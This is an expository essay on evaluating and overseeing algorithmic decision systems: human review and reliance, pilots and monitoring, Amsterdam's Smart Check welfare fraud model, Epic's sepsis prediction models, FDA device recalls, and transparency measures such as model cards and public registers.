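The usual measure of how well people review a model's output is how often they follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice, but this can mislead. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a reviewer follows it in 60% of cases, chosen at random. The reviewer responds correctly 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. If an explanation persuades the reviewer to follow the model in 80% of cases, still at random, the figure rises to 65%, even though the reviewer is no better at spotting mistakes and lets a third more of them through.

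In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% when participants got only the AI's overall advice to 66.9% when they also got explanations and separate advice for each type of data. Almost all of the change came from participants agreeing with the AI more often.

More agreement with the model improves decisions if the model is usually better than the person. This may be why explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, although their 2024 review found no significant effect. More agreement doesn't help a deployer that introduced review to catch the model's mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation brought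 it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Some additions to a model's answer seem to help people reject wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people accepted fewer wrong answers if the model cited sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give the reader something to check. A heatmap gives much less, since a clinician who sees that it highlights low bone density still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age.

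Warnings alone are a weaker remedy. The same survey describes a 400-participant test of a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only implied the advice. Each made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some settings, but people generally got no better at telling when to follow the advice they were given.

### Better ways to arrange review

One promising design has reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. The records also let the deployer count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's.

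There is weaker evidence that it matters whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for clinicians to work with a customised version of GPT-4. According to a summary of the trial, the 70 clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources. With both methods, the AI also produced a synthesis of the two opinions, which may have mattered more than the order.

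The AI may have been less independent when it saw the clinician's diagnoses first. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A deployer that wants two independent opinions should therefore record both before the clinician or the AI sees the other's.

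Another option is to have people review only the cases where the model is uncertain. In the example of 10,000 decisions, suppose the 1,000 least certain contain 120 of the 200 errors. Reviewers with the same abilities would remove 48 errors and add 26, so the total would fall from 200 to 178. Review would take 83 hours instead of 833. Most of the improvement comes from not reviewing the other 9,000 cases, because only 0.9% of them are wrong, far below the 7% break-even point.

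Experiments provide some evidence that dividing the work between people and AI improves results. Only three experiments in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with significantly better results, but the studies that divided it may have differed from the others in other ways.

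Sending reviewers only the cases the model is uncertain about works only if those include the cases it gets wrong. A model trained on biased labels can be confidently wrong, and its worst mistakes would never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, likewise stresses that oversight depends on which outputs reviewers see as well as on their competence. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the confident cases.

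Finally, the deployer should measure overrides by group. A high override rate does not prove that reviewers are careful, although some European guidance treats frequent agreement with the system as a sign that nobody is actually checking. In the first example, the reviewers overruled 374 outputs and were right about only 80.

Suppose the model clears 1,000 claims in each of two districts, and caseworkers overrule it on 20 in the first and 60 in the second. The office has someone else investigate all 80 without seeing the earlier decisions. If 15 of the 20 claims and 45 of the 60 are wrong, the caseworkers' overrides are equally accurate in both districts, and the model is missing more wrong claims in the second. If instead only 15 of the 60 are wrong, the caseworkers wrongly suspected 45 people in the second district and five in the first. The office also needs to check some claims that nobody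 overruled, because a mistake that both the model and the caseworker missed won't appear among the overrides.

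## Trying a remedy in live use and monitoring it

A correction that works on stored records can fail on new cases, because those cases differ or because developers tried many versions and picked one that did well by chance. Stored records are also complete, whereas a live system may have to score a patient before the laboratory has returned a blood test. Nobody acted on the new scores when the records were made, so the records can't show how staff will respond to them.

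A deployer can look for these problems in stages, so that each mistake affects few people. It first runs the system without acting on its outputs, then tries it on some real cases alongside the old process, and keeps measuring after full deployment.

### A silent run

In a silent run, the system scores new cases as they arrive, but decision-makers don't see the scores. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of prediction models for surgical patients, lists what a hospital can test this way, including whether data arrive in time, how many alerts the system would produce and how well it predicts. A benefit office could score every new claim for three months while caseworkers keep choosing claims as before, to learn how many letters the model would trigger and who would receive them.

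The office also needs to know whether the model was right where it disagreed with the caseworkers. Investigators should check random samples of claims that only the model flagged, claims that only the caseworkers flagged, and claims that neither flagged, without knowing which sample each claim came from.

### A pilot with a comparison group

The deployer has to let staff act on the scores to find out what happens when they do. It can limit the risk by randomly assigning half the cases to the new process and half to the old. The season, economy and staff shortages are then the same for both halves, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the process.

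Research on hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why the choice of comparison group matters. One study found 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among patients whose teams responded more slowly. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that teams may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts. Scott and colleagues instead switched on a different alert, for septic shock, at sites in random order. The share of patients who received early treatment was almost the same with and without the alert (39.0% and 38.9%), according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

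A deployer that cannot assign cases at random can compare people who score just above the threshold with people who score just below it, since the two groups should be similar. The same review reports that Gallo and colleagues did this for a warning that prompted a nurse and a doctor to confer about a patient. The share of patients who needed an escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold. This method measures the effect only near the threshold, and it fails if staff can adjust scores to move people across it.

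Such tests are rare. A 2026 paper on American medicine is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### Fixing the criteria and the sample size

Before the pilot, the deployer should write down what result would count as success, what result would stop the pilot early, and which groups it will compare. Otherwise, people who have spent years on a project can find some measure on which it did well. For the benefit office, the criteria might be at least 20% fewer investigations, no fall in the number of wrong claims found, and no group wrongly flagged noticeably more often than by the caseworkers.

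The smallest group that matters determines how long the pilot must run. Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap in which the system wrongly flags 15% of a minority and 10% of everyone else. The number of minority applicants it needs is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*k*] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *k* is how many times larger the other group is, and 7.84 comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% significance level. If the minority makes up a tenth of applicants, *k* is 9 and *n* is about 430, so the model has to process about 4,300 applications. Showing that the model's gap is five points smaller than the caseworkers' gap takes about twice as many in each half of the pilot, because both gaps are uncertain.

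### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care than most deployers, but its pilot of Smart Check, a welfare fraud algorithm, ended without a clear answer. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the system using code the city released and totals the city calculated at the journalists' request.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over this first screening so that there would be fewer investigations and a higher share of them would be justified. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the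 Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account from the same journalistic investigation.

The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose a model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Each was labelled by whether the case had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation.

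The city dropped some features on the advice of a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

#### The fairness measure

The city decided that the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged should be the same in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

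| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure and by the false positive rate, but against Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong.

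Dividing the table's second row by its third gives the share of applicants in each group who did not have the label "investigation worthy", which is 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% for Dutch applicants and 17.68 / 43.88 = 40% for non-Dutch applicants. So about 47% of the Dutch applicants in that dataset and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had the label.

The city had to choose between equalising the share of all applicants wrongly flagged and the share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged. With such different base rates, no model can equalise both unless it flags nobody wrongly. If the city had lowered the wrongly flagged share of all non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, equal to the Dutch share, 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have faced a groundless investigation, against 26% of blameless Dutch applicants. This gap would have remained because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted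 as blameless. Equalising the risk to blameless applicants at 26% would have meant wrongly flagging 10.4% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants.

Requiring equal precision as well makes the choice harder. For both groups to have the same wrongly flagged share and the same precision, the model would have to flag 34.6% of each. It would then flag 44% of the cases worth investigating in the Dutch group but only 35% in the non-Dutch group.

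Applicants who have done nothing wrong might reasonably prefer equal false positive rates to the city's measure, because the false positive rate describes their own risk of being wrongly flagged. All these figures depend on how past investigators labeled cases. If they too readily labeled non-Dutch applicants' cases as worth investigating, the true share of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants was higher than 17.68%.

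#### The first model and the correction

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured wrongful flags by its caseworkers, which few deployers do, and found that caseworkers had the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

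To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The correction substantially widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also substantially widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-off between measures mathematically guaranteed. A more accurate model could have reduced the trade-off, but reweighting by nationality adds no new information.

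#### The pilot

In 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications over several months (accounts differ on the dates). It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The number of investigations rose, and Lighthouse Reports found that they were about as likely to be justified as before.

The city's own evaluation was more favorable. It found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a site about research in the city. The pilot can't settle the disagreement because it had no comparison group. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening for all applications, so any comparison with the old method relies on figures from another period. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the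 same applications, but the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register describes staff checking applications that the model had already labelled, which is not an independent screening.

#### What might explain the reversal

The evidence suggests that the extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low. False positives had become much more common relative to misses, as a low threshold would cause. More than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the same score would mean a lower probability in practice than in training. The city's threshold of 0.56 corresponded to odds of 1.27 to 1 in training. If half of the training cases had the label, but only 7% of new applications deserved investigation and nothing else had changed, the odds would fall to 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93,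 or about 0.096 to 1, a probability of only 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

A low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and the proposed reasons for that are guesses:

- The reweighting may have overcorrected. If Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed less in 2023 than in the training data, weights designed for the old difference would push too far. But the city had not reweighted by gender, and that bias reversed as well.
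- The applicants may have changed since the earlier test, or differed from the previously investigated people on whom the city had trained the model.
- The investigators who decided which flags were wrong may have judged groups differently.
- The result may be partly chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them and 8.2% of the men. That is a 22% difference, but it amounts to 80 women and about 66 men, well within the range of chance.

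Running the model again on new applications after the reweighting, without acting on its results, might have revealed the problem before anyone was needlessly investigated. A random comparison group would have shown whether the model was at least fairer than the caseworkers.

In November 2023 the alderman responsible stopped the pilot because he could not rule out discrimination, and the council agreed the following April. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city's own figures showed that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

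### What to monitor

A successful pilot covers only the months in which it ran. Hospitals change laboratory equipment and diagnostic codes, and offices redesign their forms. *From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic re-evaluation. Outcomes are the best evidence of performance but arrive late, so a deployer should also follow measures that give earlier warning:

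| Measure | Typically available | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual inputs | Same day | A new form, code or instrument |
| Share flagged, by group | Within days | Different cases, or a fault in the score |
| Overrides by staff, by group | Within weeks | Worse advice, or less careful review |
| Results for flagged cases | Months | A change in precision |
| Results for a random sample of unflagged cases | Months | A change in misses |

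The share of cases a system flags normally varies from week to week. An office that handles 500 claims a week and usually flags 10% should expect weekly figures between about 6% and 14% (three standard errors either way), and should investigate a week outside that range. For a group with 25 claims a week, the office would have to combine about three months of claims to get a range of 5% to 15%. A sudden failure for that group could therefore go unnoticed for some time, so it is worth reading complaints from that group individually.

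A system's behaviour can change quickly, as happened with sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

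The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker. A hospital can use alert counts to decide when to investigate a model, but it needs data on outcomes to determine whether the model has got worse. If the base rate has changed but the features still predict the outcome in the same way, rescaling the scores or moving the threshold may be enough. If the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed, the developer has to retrain the model.

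### The Epic sepsis model

Those alerts came from a model sold by Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it before outsiders had properly tested it. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes and warns staff if the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63% of the time. Epic's fact sheet had given 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%),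 and only about 12% of the 6,971 patients it flagged had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so she may learn nothing new from an alert that follows the order.

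#### The redesigned version

Epic released a second version in 2022 that used a different type of model and let hospitals tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of a sepsis prediction model on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version triggered alerts while the old one ran silently.

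| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a sepsis patient above another patient | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Precision when catching 60% of sepsis cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The redesign clearly improved the model, and the researchers found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group whose results differed much from what its rate of sepsis would predict. But most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

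Performance also varied between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or get far too many alerts. Like the original model, this one did worse at the specialist centres, where patients are more complex. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the model could give a reliable score, because it needs a blood count in the first hour. All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, and the study did not examine whether it saved lives.

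Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the untuned version during a silent run at three hospitals near Boston. When they counted each of 31,951 stays once, the model ranked patients correctly 86% of the time, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged its predictions for the same stays hour by hour, as staff would see them, the figure fell to 62%, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

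The usual method, which counts each hospital stay once, makes the model look better than it is. For patients who develop sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days), so they have less time to set off a false alarm. The per-stay figure may still be useful to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but a hospital that plans to interrupt nurses with alerts needs the hourly figure. The 62% is lower than the hourly results at the four health systems where the model was tuned (75% to 85% over 12 hours), perhaps because of the tuning, though the methods also differed.

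Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to interrupt staff less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hourly ranking figure dropped to 53%, little better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later, correct alert. A hospital therefore has to test the model together with its muting rule.

The study could have missed a sizable racial gap, because only 77 of the 4,015 stays by black patients involved sepsis. The model caught 60% of those cases, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

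*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other models also did worse outside the company's own tests. Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models, as Vaidya reported for TechTarget. The results for the redesigned sepsis model partly support that reply.

### When the system changes its own evidence

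When staff act on a model's output, they change the outcomes that the deployer uses to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 60. The records will show 30 deteriorations, so the model's precision will appear to be 30% instead of 60%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem and uses causal inference methods to address it.

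Retraining on such records can make a good model dangerous. The new version would give patients like these lower risk scores because the records show that they usually recover. Doctors would then treat fewer of them early, and more would deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that few developers take this into account.

The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

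The benefit office doesn't know the outcomes of claims it never checked. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong. The model flags 200 claims in district A and 50 in district B, and investigators find that 30% of the flagged claims in each district are wrong. The office therefore records 60 wrong claims from A and 15 from B. If it treats every unchecked claim as correct, the next model will predict that claims from A are four times as likely to be wrong, and the office will send still more investigators there.

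Checking a random sample of unflagged claims breaks the loop. If the office checks one in 20 and counts each checked claim as 20 when it retrains the model, the 85 wrong claims missed in B will be represented in the data at about their true number. The sample would contain only about four of them, so the office should combine results over many months. It should also record why it checked each claim, so that it can tell random checks from flagged cases and weight them correctly.

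Hospitals have fewer options, since they cannot withhold an effective treatment to see what would happen without it. They can record when staff saw an alert and what they did next. They can also introduce a new model in some wards before others, so that outcomes in the later wards remain unaffected by it for a while.

### Updates and recalls of medical devices

Retraining produces a new model, which can fail in new ways. American medical regulation shows how hard this is to manage. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI. The agency reviews a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant changes.

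Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer states what may change and how it will test the changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients not in its training data. The developers also checked that it was not appreciably worse for any subgroup.

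Few manufacturers use this option. A study reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an approved plan. In the EU, manufacturers often leave a model unchanged after it goes on sale because of the cost of a new assessment (*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The proposed reform would allow similar plans, but such plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee.

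Leaving a model unchanged lets it drift, but changing it is also risky. Chen (2025) reports in JMIR Medical Informatics that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices.

Two studies have counted those recalls, which can mean a correction as well as a withdrawal:

| | Lee and colleagues (2025) | Ren and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled at least once | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
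| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 of 182 events) | Use other than as the manufacturer expected (12 of 43 devices) |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of recalls occurring within a year of clearance was about twice as high for AI-enabled devices as for all devices cleared by the same route. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A hospital can therefore keep using a device for years after its manufacturer has acknowledged a fault.

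Two studies suggest that testing medical devices before sale helps. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Their evidence was much weaker after they adjusted for other differences. Manufacturers that test more may also be more careful in other ways.

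A low recall rate does not show that devices still in use work well, because a recall can happen only after someone notices a problem and reports it. A model that gradually misses more patients produces no obvious malfunction. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee that performance.

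## Requiring disclosure about the system

People outside an organisation who know enough about its system may notice a fault that its staff missed. Laws and policies therefore make organisations publish facts about their models, or tell people when a model has affected them. Disclosure does not itself change the label, the training data, the model or the threshold, so it improves a system only if someone reads and understands the information and can act on it, and the organisation then responds.

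People drop out at each step between receiving a notice and getting a correction. Suppose the benefit office wrongly flags 1,000 people and tells each of them that a model was involved. If half of them read the notice, half of those understand it, a fifth of those have the time and evidence to object, and the office corrects half of the cases they bring, 25 people get a correction. A public register needs fewer readers, because one skilled and influential journalist or lawyer may be enough. A document for buyers may also need only one reader, if that person can refuse to sign the contract.

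### Documents for buyers and users

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It should cover the model's training, test results, intended uses and limitations. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019), which proposed the format, calls for separate results for different groups of people. A dataset description covers the training data, including who collected and labelled it. With both, a hospital could check before buying whether the developer had tested the model on patients like its own.

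Many cards don't contain enough for that. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table gives the share of cards that included each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
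|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few described where it fails. The cards that reported test results tended to give one score for the whole test set, which can hide a high error rate in a minority. Model-building software wrote about 85% of the environmental sections. Sections on limitations are harder to automate, because someone who knows the data has to notice, for example, that the data include few older patients.

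Liang and colleagues identified sections by keyword, so they may have missed some. Many models on the site are experiments that nobody uses to make decisions about people. Later studies still find large gaps, though they measure different things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while over 80% had nothing on how to interpret its output. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that 97,940 automatically generated inventories of models' components contained, on average, 19.5% of the model-card information they should have.

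Large developers of language models have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall since 2024 may come from new criteria and newly included companies, but some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

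No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model can solve such problems or saw the answers in training. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more open than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions, but there were only four of them.

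Even a full list of training data would leave out much of what a buyer needs. California and the EU require developers of large models to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such rules won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind a system stay hidden. For example, a benefit office could truthfully disclose that it trained its model on 3,400 past investigations, but readers still wouldn't know about the choices that give rise to label bias, such as how investigators selected those claims and what they counted as an error.

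### Public registers

A public register lists the systems a government uses. Britain has had a standard template for its register since 2021, but few organisations used it at first. Computer Weekly reported that in March 2024 the register held seven records, and that only eight of 32 organisations had told the National Audit Office they always or usually complied. The government had announced the month before that central departments would have to take part. By April 2026 the register held 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

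By the end of 2025, UK government departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The target they met did not cover public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, tools adopted after March, or tools that departments had failed to identify. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows organisations to withhold information if publishing it could harm law enforcement, harm commercial interests, or help people to game the system, and all three grounds could apply to a model that detects fraud.

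Nearly all Australian federal agencies that must publish a statement on their use of AI have done so, but the content is often poor. The requirement covers 115 of the country's 126 federal agencies, and 112 of those have published a statement, according to ANU Cybernetics' tracker, *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. The tracker also compares the statements' wording, and it found no original wording in the health department's. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that a review led by University of Sydney researchers found many agencies' statements hard to find or uninformative.

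New York State published its first inventory in December 2025. Only 13 of about 100 agencies reported any tools that could directly affect the public, for a total of 19, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The list left out the face recognition that the motor vehicle department has used since 2010 to detect fraud. It included one agency's use of Dataminr, a threat monitor, but not the State Police's use of the same product. The state's technology office did not check what agencies reported.

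New York City has similar problems. In 2023, the state comptroller made three recommendations on how the city should govern AI. In a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026, the comptroller found that the city had only partly implemented each one, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city had not finished its rules for approving tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

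The city's annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of tools, but residents still had no official procedure for complaining about one. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to create that procedure. The law required the city to set up the office by June, but by the time of the audit the city had announced only that it had budgeted for six posts.

### What one register entry can show

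The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, is much more detailed than most of the documents described so far. It states that the city scored every welfare application, using 15 pieces of data on matters such as housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. It also describes how one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The entry names the impact assessments the city carried out, gives an email address, and states that the city stopped using the system in September 2023.

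The entry gives an applicant enough information to ask useful questions, such as whether the city has the right figure for their savings. But it contains no error rates, threshold or results by group, so the applicant cannot judge whether the model worked. They also cannot learn from the entry whether the model flagged them or why.

The entry is also out of date in a way that favours the city. It still contains the city's claims, made before the pilot, that the model chooses cases better than a staff member and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot, but did not add the results or remove its promise of a decision once the pilot ends. Readers can learn from the entry that the city stopped using the system, but not why.

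Requiring the city to publish numbers would have helped more than requiring a longer description. If the entry had listed how many people in each group the model flagged and how many of those flags were wrong, updated after every test, the figures would have contradicted the entry's claims.

### Notices and reasons for the people affected

Few people will look through a register before they apply for a benefit. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, research for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), found that when more is at stake, people think it more important to get the information before or when they encounter the algorithm. A notice can give them the information then, and a statement of reasons after the decision can show them what to challenge. American lenders, for example, have long had to give applicants the main reasons for refusing them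 credit.

Giving people the reasons for a decision is most useful for correcting mistakes in an individual's record. If the letter tells the taxi driver that his recorded income halved in March, he can send the missing payslip. A notice that only mentions "automated tools" doesn't tell him what to correct.

Even a good explanation of an individual decision rarely exposes bias. Suppose the office flags 30% of taxi drivers whose claims are correct and 10% of clerks whose claims are correct, and every letter truthfully gives irregular income as the reason. A lawyer who collected 500 of these letters would still need to know how many drivers and clerks filed correct claims and were not flagged, and only the office has those figures. No individual letter would have revealed the bias in the Dutch student-finance rule either.

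Notices also leave the work of contesting errors to the people affected, who have the least time and money for it. The deployer can reduce that burden by including a simple way to object in the notice and pausing any penalty until someone has resolved the objection. It can also count successful objections by group, which would help it find faults in the system as well as settle individual complaints.

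### Whether disclosure has changed systems

There is little direct evidence that disclosure makes systems more accurate or fairer. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment, but it measured downloads. They wrote detailed model cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups, though the timing coincided with Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29% (uncertainty range 11% to 48%) and did not change significantly in the comparison group.

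An increase in downloads doesn't necessarily show that people made better choices. A useful card could reduce downloads, since describing a serious limitation should lead some people to reject the model. The experiment did not record what people used the models for or whether any developer fixed a fault.

Scoring companies on transparency can lead them to disclose more. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 criteria. Wan and colleagues also report that some companies set up internal procedures for disclosure. But the average score fell the following year, and these results don't show whether any company improved its model.

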